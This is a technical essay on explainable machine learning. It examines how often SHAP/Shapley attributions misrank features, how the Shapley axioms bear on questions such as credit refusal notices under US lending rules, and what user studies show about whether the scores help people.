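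The I1 problem looks no smaller when counted by individual feature. Across all the predictions, a feature is irrelevant in 816,512 cases, and SHAP gives it a non-zero score in 781,696 of them, or 96 percent. These scores may be small, but requiring a score of exactly 0 would mean rejecting SHAP for almost every function, so I1 is a poor measure of how badly the scores mislead.

The most extreme failure, in which every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one, occurs in just over 1,500 predictions, or about 0.15 percent. Huang and Marques-Silva's example is another version of the silent alarm example.

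These functions are also unlike trained models. Choosing one at random amounts to tossing a coin for the output at each input, so changing a single feature reverses the output half the time. In a lender's model, a higher income usually helps an applicant whatever her other features are. Only 2,170 of the 65,536 functions, or 3.3 percent, are consistent in this way, with no feature that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. The enumeration is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical lender's model would misrank features.

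### Models built from data

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets that have yes-or-no features and follow artificial logical rules. One of them, mux6, is like a larger version of the switch: two features select which of four others determines the output.

A few months later, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two decision trees published by other researchers. One diagnoses meningococcal disease from nine features, such as age and headache, and the other predicts whether a watermelon is ripe. They also built five decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that different paths can lead to the same node.

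| Models | Features | Predictions checked | Misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trees for artificial rules | 6 to 10 | 3,200 | 31% |
| Meningococcal disease tree | 9 | 768 | 20% |
| Watermelon tree | 6 | 486 | 17% |
| Five decision diagrams | 6 to 8 | 866 | 26% |

The rates range from 3 to 59 percent for the six trees and from 11.5 to 33 percent for the diagrams. Misranking occurred in all thirteen models, so it isn't confined to models designed to show it.

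The five diagrams are weaker evidence about trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva built each one using only records that didn't contradict one another, which left 66 of the 88 records in a dataset of surgical patients. Three of the other datasets come from the MONK's problems, a set of artificial puzzles for testing learning algorithms.

A misranking in this table can also be trivial. A prediction counts if any irrelevant feature outranks any relevant one, even if both are near the bottom of the list. Such a pair becomes more likely as the number of features grows. With 200 features, nearly every prediction could count as misranked even if the right features are at the top.

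For the six trees, Huang and Marques-Silva reported how often an irrelevant feature ranked in the top two for datasets with six features, or in the top three for the others.

| Dataset | Any misranking | Irrelevant feature near the top |
|---|---|---|
| corral | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 32.3% | 0% |

The mux6 dataset had the most misranking, but an irrelevant feature never ranked in its top two. Of all 3,200 predictions, about 13 percent had an irrelevant feature near the top, and 31 percent had misranking of any kind. I3 and I4 never occurred in these six trees. In the meningococcal disease tree, a relevant feature scored 0 for two of the 768 possible patients.

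### Scores with opposite signs

Huang and Marques-Silva rank features by the absolute size of their scores, so their counts include cases where the irrelevant feature pushed against the prediction. In the meningococcal disease tree, petechiae (small spots on the skin) guarantee a diagnosis. The tree also predicts the disease for a boy over five from a rural area who has no petechiae and isn't vomiting. His age and rural home together guarantee this prediction, and so do his age and the absence of vomiting.

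| Feature | Score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Over five | 0.357 | Yes |
| No petechiae | −0.143 | No |
| No vomiting | 0.045 | Yes |
| Rural area | 0.045 | Yes |

The absence of petechiae is irrelevant but has the second-largest score by size, so this patient counts as misranked. The score is negative, though, and a doctor would probably take it to mean that the missing spots made the disease less likely, which is true of the tree and makes medical sense. But a doctor who looked only at the size of the scores could be misled.

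Huang and Marques-Silva's own example, from the xd6 dataset, is similar. The dataset's rule outputs 1 if features 1 to 3 are all 1, or features 4 to 6 are, or features 7 to 9 are. In their example, only features 4 and 6 are 1, so the output is 0. These two features are irrelevant because feature 5 is 0, so their group can't all be 1. They rank above six relevant features, which Huang and Marques-Silva say would mislead a decision maker. For the rule itself, the exact scores are −0.28 for feature 5, +0.08 for features 4 and 6, and −0.03 for each of the other six. Feature 5 is rightly ranked first, and the scores for features 4 and 6 are rightly positive because these features made an output of 1 more likely.

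Some misranked features do push the same way as the prediction, as the decisive and irrelevant features did in the four-input model when 40 percent of cases had x₂ = 1. These cases are harder to excuse because the user can't detect the misranking from the signs. The counts for trained models include both these cases and cases like the boy's, so the share of seriously misleading explanations could be well below the rates in the first table of trained models.

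### Treating all inputs as equally likely

These studies also calculate SHAP scores as if every combination of feature values were equally common. Changing how common the values are can change the scores, but not which features are relevant.

A simpler diagnostic rule predicts a disease if a patient has spots or if she has all three of fever, headache and a stiff neck. Our patient has these three signs but no spots. The rule would predict the disease with or without spots, so their absence is irrelevant. If each sign is present in half of patients, the absence of spots scores −0.27 and each of the other signs scores +0.23, so the irrelevant feature ranks first. If only 10 percent of patients have spots and the other signs stay as common, the absence of spots scores −0.05 and each of the other signs scores +0.28. The misranking disappears once fewer than 45 percent of patients have spots.

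Realistic frequencies could also create misrankings in other models, so we can't assume that the published rates are too high. But they are rates for an unusual population. The boy's scores add up to about 0.28, so the tree's average output is 0.72. That means it diagnoses the disease in 72 percent of the 768 possible patients, a higher share than most clinics would see.

Huang and Marques-Silva also gave every possible input the same weight when they counted misrankings in the eight trees, so a combination of symptoms that no doctor has ever seen counts as much as a common one. Someone using a tree for diagnosis would want to know how often SHAP misranks features for the patients who actually come in.

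### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, their program for estimating scores in the sufficiency game. They used eleven datasets and five kinds of model, and explained 50 predictions for each dataset except MNIST (handwritten digits), for which they explained 20.

They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in the two lists, then the top two, and so on up to the top five. At each step it records the share of features the lists have in common. The first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, so agreement at the top counts most. Two identical lists score 0.97, and two lists that agree only on the first feature score 0.69.

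The averages that Létoffé and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. They ranked the SHAP scores once with their signs and once by absolute size, so each dataset has two averages. The table shows seven of the datasets, along with the average score that two random orderings would get.

| Dataset | Features | Average agreement | Random orderings |
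|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 and 0.53 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 and 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | 42 | 0.19 and 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 and 0.42 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0 and 0 | 0.002 |

Iris has only four features, so a perfect score is 0.94 and its average of 0.84 is close to complete agreement. Agreement on spambase is far from complete but more than ten times what chance would produce. Only MNIST fits the description of no correlation. The averages on the other four datasets range from 0.05 to 0.43.

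The results show that the choice of program often changes the ranking, and the change is usually large when there are many features. The reason is harder to identify because several things change at once across the datasets. The models for the small datasets are mostly logistic regression or decision trees, and Létoffé and colleagues computed their SHAP scores with the library's exact method. They used a sampling method for boosted trees and the neural network. The low agreement for these models could come from the different games, sampling error or the number of features.

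Disagreement between the two programs also doesn't show which one is wrong. When the sample is sparse, nuSHAP can wrongly classify a set of features as sufficient. In MNIST, a few pixels may be enough to single out one image from the whole sample. If the two programs share no top features there, nuSHAP's ranking could be the worse one. A fair test would need a third standard that neither program uses to calculate its scores.

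### Estimation error

All the misranking rates above come from exact SHAP scores. The SHAP library usually estimates the scores, which can add further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on their six trees by giving the library a uniform sample of inputs, to match the assumptions of the exact calculation, and counting how many pairs of features it put in the wrong order.

The library reproduced the exact order in only 113 of the 3,200 predictions, or 3.5 percent. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a single swapped pair makes an order of ten features inexact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get 22.5 of them wrong on average. The library got at most 8 pairs wrong in 70 percent of predictions and at most 12 in 95 percent. In the two datasets with ten features, it never got more than 16 wrong.

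Ties may account for some of the errors. In the xd6 example, six features have the same score under the dataset's rule, and any estimate will put them in some order. If the count treats the order of tied features as an error, it exaggerates the problem. Users need to know whether the estimate confuses features with clearly different scores, and a count of wrong pairs doesn't show this.

Estimation error isn't a reason to reject the axioms, because it would occur even if the exact scores were perfect explanations. It is also easier to fix, because a user can compute the exact scores for a model with few features. That isn't possible with hundreds of features, where estimation error may worsen a misranking in the exact scores or hide one.

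### What a decisive study would need

A better estimate would start with models that people use, chosen before anyone knows how SHAP behaves on them. The thirteen models above are too few and too unusual. Checking more predictions from the same models wouldn't help much. If 20 percent of a model's predictions are misranked, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. But the rates for the six trees range from 3 to 59 percent, so the rate for a model that hasn't been checked is far more uncertain.

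The predictions should come from real cases, with realistic frequencies for the feature values. Researchers should compute exact scores wherever they can, so that estimation error isn't mistaken for misranking. They should also report how often an irrelevant feature ranks first, how large the gap is, and whether its score has the same sign as the scores of the relevant features it outranks.

The hardest part of measuring how often misranking happens is finding a correct answer to compare the scores with. Researchers can generate artificial data from a known rule and train a model on it. They then know which features matter in the rule, but the model may have learned something else, and artificial rules may be unlike real ones. They can also check directly which features are relevant to a small tree's prediction. This takes too long for large neural networks, and a feature may count as relevant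 only because of inputs that never occur.

Another option is to change features to other realistic values and see whether the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are closer to this. This test works for complex models too, and it doesn't favor SHAP or nuSHAP by design. The results would still depend on which realistic changes are made and whether features are changed together or one at a time. Changing them one at a time would favor leave-one-out.

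## Which question an attribution should answer

People who disagree about the axioms are often asking different questions about the same prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use the example of a refused credit applicant to show how much the answers can differ. They measure her default risk in log-odds, a rescaled probability, relative to a reference profile that the lender would approve. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of her credit limit) together add 4 to her score, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on her record. Her score is therefore 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference.

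### Four questions about one refusal

If each factor is either at her value or at the reference value, the answers are as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is her score 9.5 above the reference? | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, history 2, utilization 2 |
| What guarantees the refusal? | History and utilization, together with either delinquency or inquiries |
| What would change the decision? | Correcting history alone, utilization alone, or both delinquency and inquiries |
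| What does the model rely on in general? | Her record can't show this |

Someone who asks why her score is above the reference wants the whole 9.5 difference explained, which is what efficiency requires. Symmetry is reasonable because history and utilization have no effect without each other, and there is no reason to favor one. The dummy axiom gives no credit to features that never affect the score, and linearity lets the lender explain the parts of a model separately. All four axioms suit this question, but they don't determine which reference to use.

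Efficiency doesn't help someone who wants to change the decision. Correcting one problem at a time lowers the score by 4 for history, 4 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. These effects add up to 13.5, so attributions that add up to 9.5 must understate at least one of them. Linearity doesn't help either. Correcting only delinquency or only inquiries leaves her refused, but correcting both gets her approved.

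Symmetry is a problem when the advice is limited to a few corrections. Correcting delinquency and either history or utilization lowers the score by 7, the most that any two corrections can. A symmetric rule has to score history and utilization equally, so it can't rank delinquency above one and below the other. The top two features under leave-one-out are history and utilization, and correcting both lowers the score by only 4. The top two under the Shapley value are delinquency and inquiries, and correcting both lowers it by 5.5.

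If the question is what guarantees the refusal, the answer is a set of features, so there is no total to divide. The dummy axiom should be the stronger version here, in which a feature scores 0 if it is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Linearity has little use, as in the sufficiency game.

What the model relies on in general depends on the other applicants. If few of them have both a short history and high utilization, the interaction between those two features will matter little overall, although it is enough to reverse this refusal. Efficiency and linearity make sense for dividing up a model's total performance, but efficiency and symmetry can mislead someone selecting features. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first therefore applies to choosing axioms as well as methods.

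### What people expect of an explanation

The second half of Kumar and colleagues' paper starts from three reasons for wanting explanations, taken from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas: to respect the person affected by a decision, to teach that person how to get a different result, and to let people debate whether the model's rules are justified. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values aren't naturally suited to any of these purposes, though they say many of their criticisms apply to other methods too.

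Respect is hard to measure, so they turn to research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's review found that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer "Why P rather than Q?" For a SHAP score, Q is the average output, and Kumar and colleagues object that this average may be an outcome nobody would expect, or even an impossible one. In the honors student's tree, for example, the average was 17/12 activities, which the tree never predicts.

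Merrick and Taly had already offered a good answer to the complaint about the average. They read the scores as explaining why the output is f(x) instead of f(r), where r is an individual from a reference population, so each comparison is with a possible outcome. However, someone still has to choose the reference population.

People are also selective about which contrasts they mention. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When people explain why one beetle's wings are long and another's are not, they should prefer to mention the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. Kumar and colleagues call this selectivity "fundamentally at odds" with splitting the prediction additively. The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because Shapley values can also favor the temperature. For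 a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, they are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one mutation, where the mutation and the temperature get 1/2 each.

Their example about changing an outcome has one feature, x, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model f = 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the attribution to x is +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the highest possible output, and any change to x would lower it. Choosing a better reference doesn't solve this problem in general, because the effect of changing one feature alone is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. For the credit applicant, correcting utilization alone lowers the score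 by 4, but the formula averages this with contributions of 0 and gives 2.

Kumar and colleagues cite user studies on whether people can use the scores to judge a model. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson (2018) described a meeting where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. The managers could have made this mistake with any ranking of features, whatever axioms it satisfied. Of these studies, only Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores help with a task, and they found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

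Molnar's defence of SHAP does little to answer these findings. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he lists the worry that people may not understand SHAP among perfectionists' complaints. He replies that the scores match simple models, but that doesn't show that people understand the scores.

### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

US credit law is a useful test because it requires explanations and gives some guidance on choosing them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying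 score.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that neither the statute nor the regulation defines a principal reason well. Under the CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

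The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The two methods can give different results, as in this made-up scorecard, where more points are better.

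| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Utilization | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 160 | 55 | 170 | 65 |

Payment history comes first in one comparison and utilization in the other. Apart from the sign, the shortfalls equal the Shapley values computed by interventional averaging with the same group as the reference population. They satisfy efficiency because they add up to the gap in total points, but they do so only because the scorecard is a sum. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value would give the same numbers. The accepted methods therefore give no reason to prefer the Shapley value over its rivals, and they don't extend directly to a model with interactions, where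 a factor has no separate number of points.

The lending rule's closest requirement to a Shapley axiom is that the reasons for a refusal must relate only to factors the system scored. This rules out citing a feature the model ignores. The dummy axiom also rules out such features, except under conditional averaging. The rule doesn't imply efficiency, because the notice gives the applicant no numbers and no total. It has no counterpart to linearity either, because if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment alone.

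Parts of the commentary concern what guaranteed a refusal, not the gap in points. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants who have, say, declared bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that specific factor. A Shapley attribution of the default score could rank the bankruptcy low, while an attribution of the yes-or-no decision would rank no other feature above it.

The purposes of the notice also raise the question of what applicants could change. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that notices should discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. It also said that lenders who use post-hoc explanations, which only approximate a model, must be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notice requirements remain in force.

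### Shapley values in credit notices

Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for these notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They compare a refused applicant with a reference profile that the lender would accept, and divide the difference in log-odds among the features. For two features, they average over the two orders in which the features can be changed, because they find this natural. They then show that extending this to any number of features gives Baseline Shapley.

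This is a strong case for efficiency if the lender wants to account for a score gap. The method also leaves the choice of reference point to the lender. Nair and colleagues say any reference point will work, and discuss profiles of the best values, profiles of typical values, and the nearest point at which the applicant would be accepted. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice favors a reference close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know where she fell short of qualifying.

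The factor that contributes most to an applicant's score gap can depend on which passing applicants she is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and utilization of 53 percent. Delinquency contributes most when she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who just passed. When the comparison group is passing applicants with delinquency histories more like hers, whose average utilization is 27 percent, revolving credit contributes most. The axioms hold in both comparisons, and her record and the model are the same.

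Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, uses leave-one-out to answer a separate question, how much a characteristic adds to what we know about an applicant's default risk. Suppose 10 percent of people with her other characteristics default, and 20 percent of those who also share her utilization do. Knowing her utilization multiplies her odds of default by 2.25, so utilization adds log(2.25) = 0.81. Sudjianto and Burakov accept that these values needn't add up, and say that they aren't reasons for a refusal, because such reasons have to explain the score.

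The applicant at the start of this section illustrates the main weakness of using Shapley values for notices. A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting utilization would lower her score more than correcting either of them. Shanklin and colleagues note that if the utilization entry were a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Their defense of the Shapley ranking depends on reading "principal reasons" as the factors with the largest shares of the score gap, which the regulation doesn't require.

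They don't recommend leave-one-out instead, because it gives 0 to both factors when either one alone would trigger a penalty. The problem is also smaller when the notice is longer. A notice with four reasons would name all of this applicant's factors, so the choice of rule matters most for models with many more factors than a notice can list.

### A test with fraud analysts

Whether any of these scores help people has to be tested. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short text reasons based on them. They then judged whether the case was risky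 and rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The study compared eight ways of filling in absent features, as well as a control with no explanation. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to the control, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The last column shows how often the explanation's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful estimate of the same scores.

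| Absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Right top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Set to their averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Drawn together from the data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional on the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
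| Taken from counterfactual inputs | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Taken from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

None of the accuracy figures differs reliably from 1. Confidence rose most with the conditional and counterfactual versions, which also showed the wrong top feature most often. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. That is plausible, but testing it directly would mean checking how often people followed the model when it was wrong.

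No standard benchmark score was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Insertion AUC measures how quickly the model's certainty rises as we add features in order of importance. The version based on cases with chosen outputs scored best on it, at 0.95, but people found that version confusing. Setting absent features to zero did best on the matching test of removing features, but people rated it the least clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

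The accuracy result is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests. If the reviews were split equally among the nine conditions, each condition had about 415. An 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 percent accuracy would require about 1,250 independent reviews per condition. Based on the reported standard errors, the best version's odds ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful gain.

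It also can't show which axioms are better, because all eight versions use Shapley's formula. The bar chart showed only four features, and the fraud data had 54, so participants couldn't have checked whether the scores added up, as efficiency requires, or seen any benefit from it.

### Evidence that would decide between axioms

Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a study because each one assumes which question an explanation should answer. One common test keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. For "x₁ or x₂" with both true, an explanation that names only x₁ completely passes the first test and completely fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests, and a third that checks how well an explanation's scores predict changes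 in the output, can rank opposite explanations of the same prediction highest.

A study of the axioms would vary only the attribution rule and keep the model, the game and the display fixed. For credit notices, researchers could plant an error in each participant's credit file, choose cases where the rules name different factors, and count how many people find the error. They could also ask participants what they would change, then run the model to check whether that change would get them the loan. If leave-one-out notices worked better than Shapley notices, that would be evidence against requiring efficiency for this use, since leave-one-out satisfies the other three axioms. If a direct search for the most helpful short list worked better than both, the symmetry requirement would be a likely reason, because such a search can name one of two interacting factors and leave out the other.

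Auditing needs a different test. Researchers could build models that rely on several stand-ins for race, give auditors scores from different attribution rules, and compare how often the auditors notice that reliance. The efficiency axiom could make it harder to notice by shrinking each stand-in's score, or easier by keeping their combined credit from vanishing.

Efficiency should also be tested on explaining a difference, the task where it is most likely to help. One group of participants would see the applicant's scores as 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilization. Another group would see the same scores for delinquency and inquiries, but a single score of 4 for history and utilization together. Both lists add up to 9.5, but only the second shows the interaction. If the second group better predicted what happens when the applicant corrects her utilization,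 the problem would be requiring one number per feature, and the requirement that explanations add up could stay.
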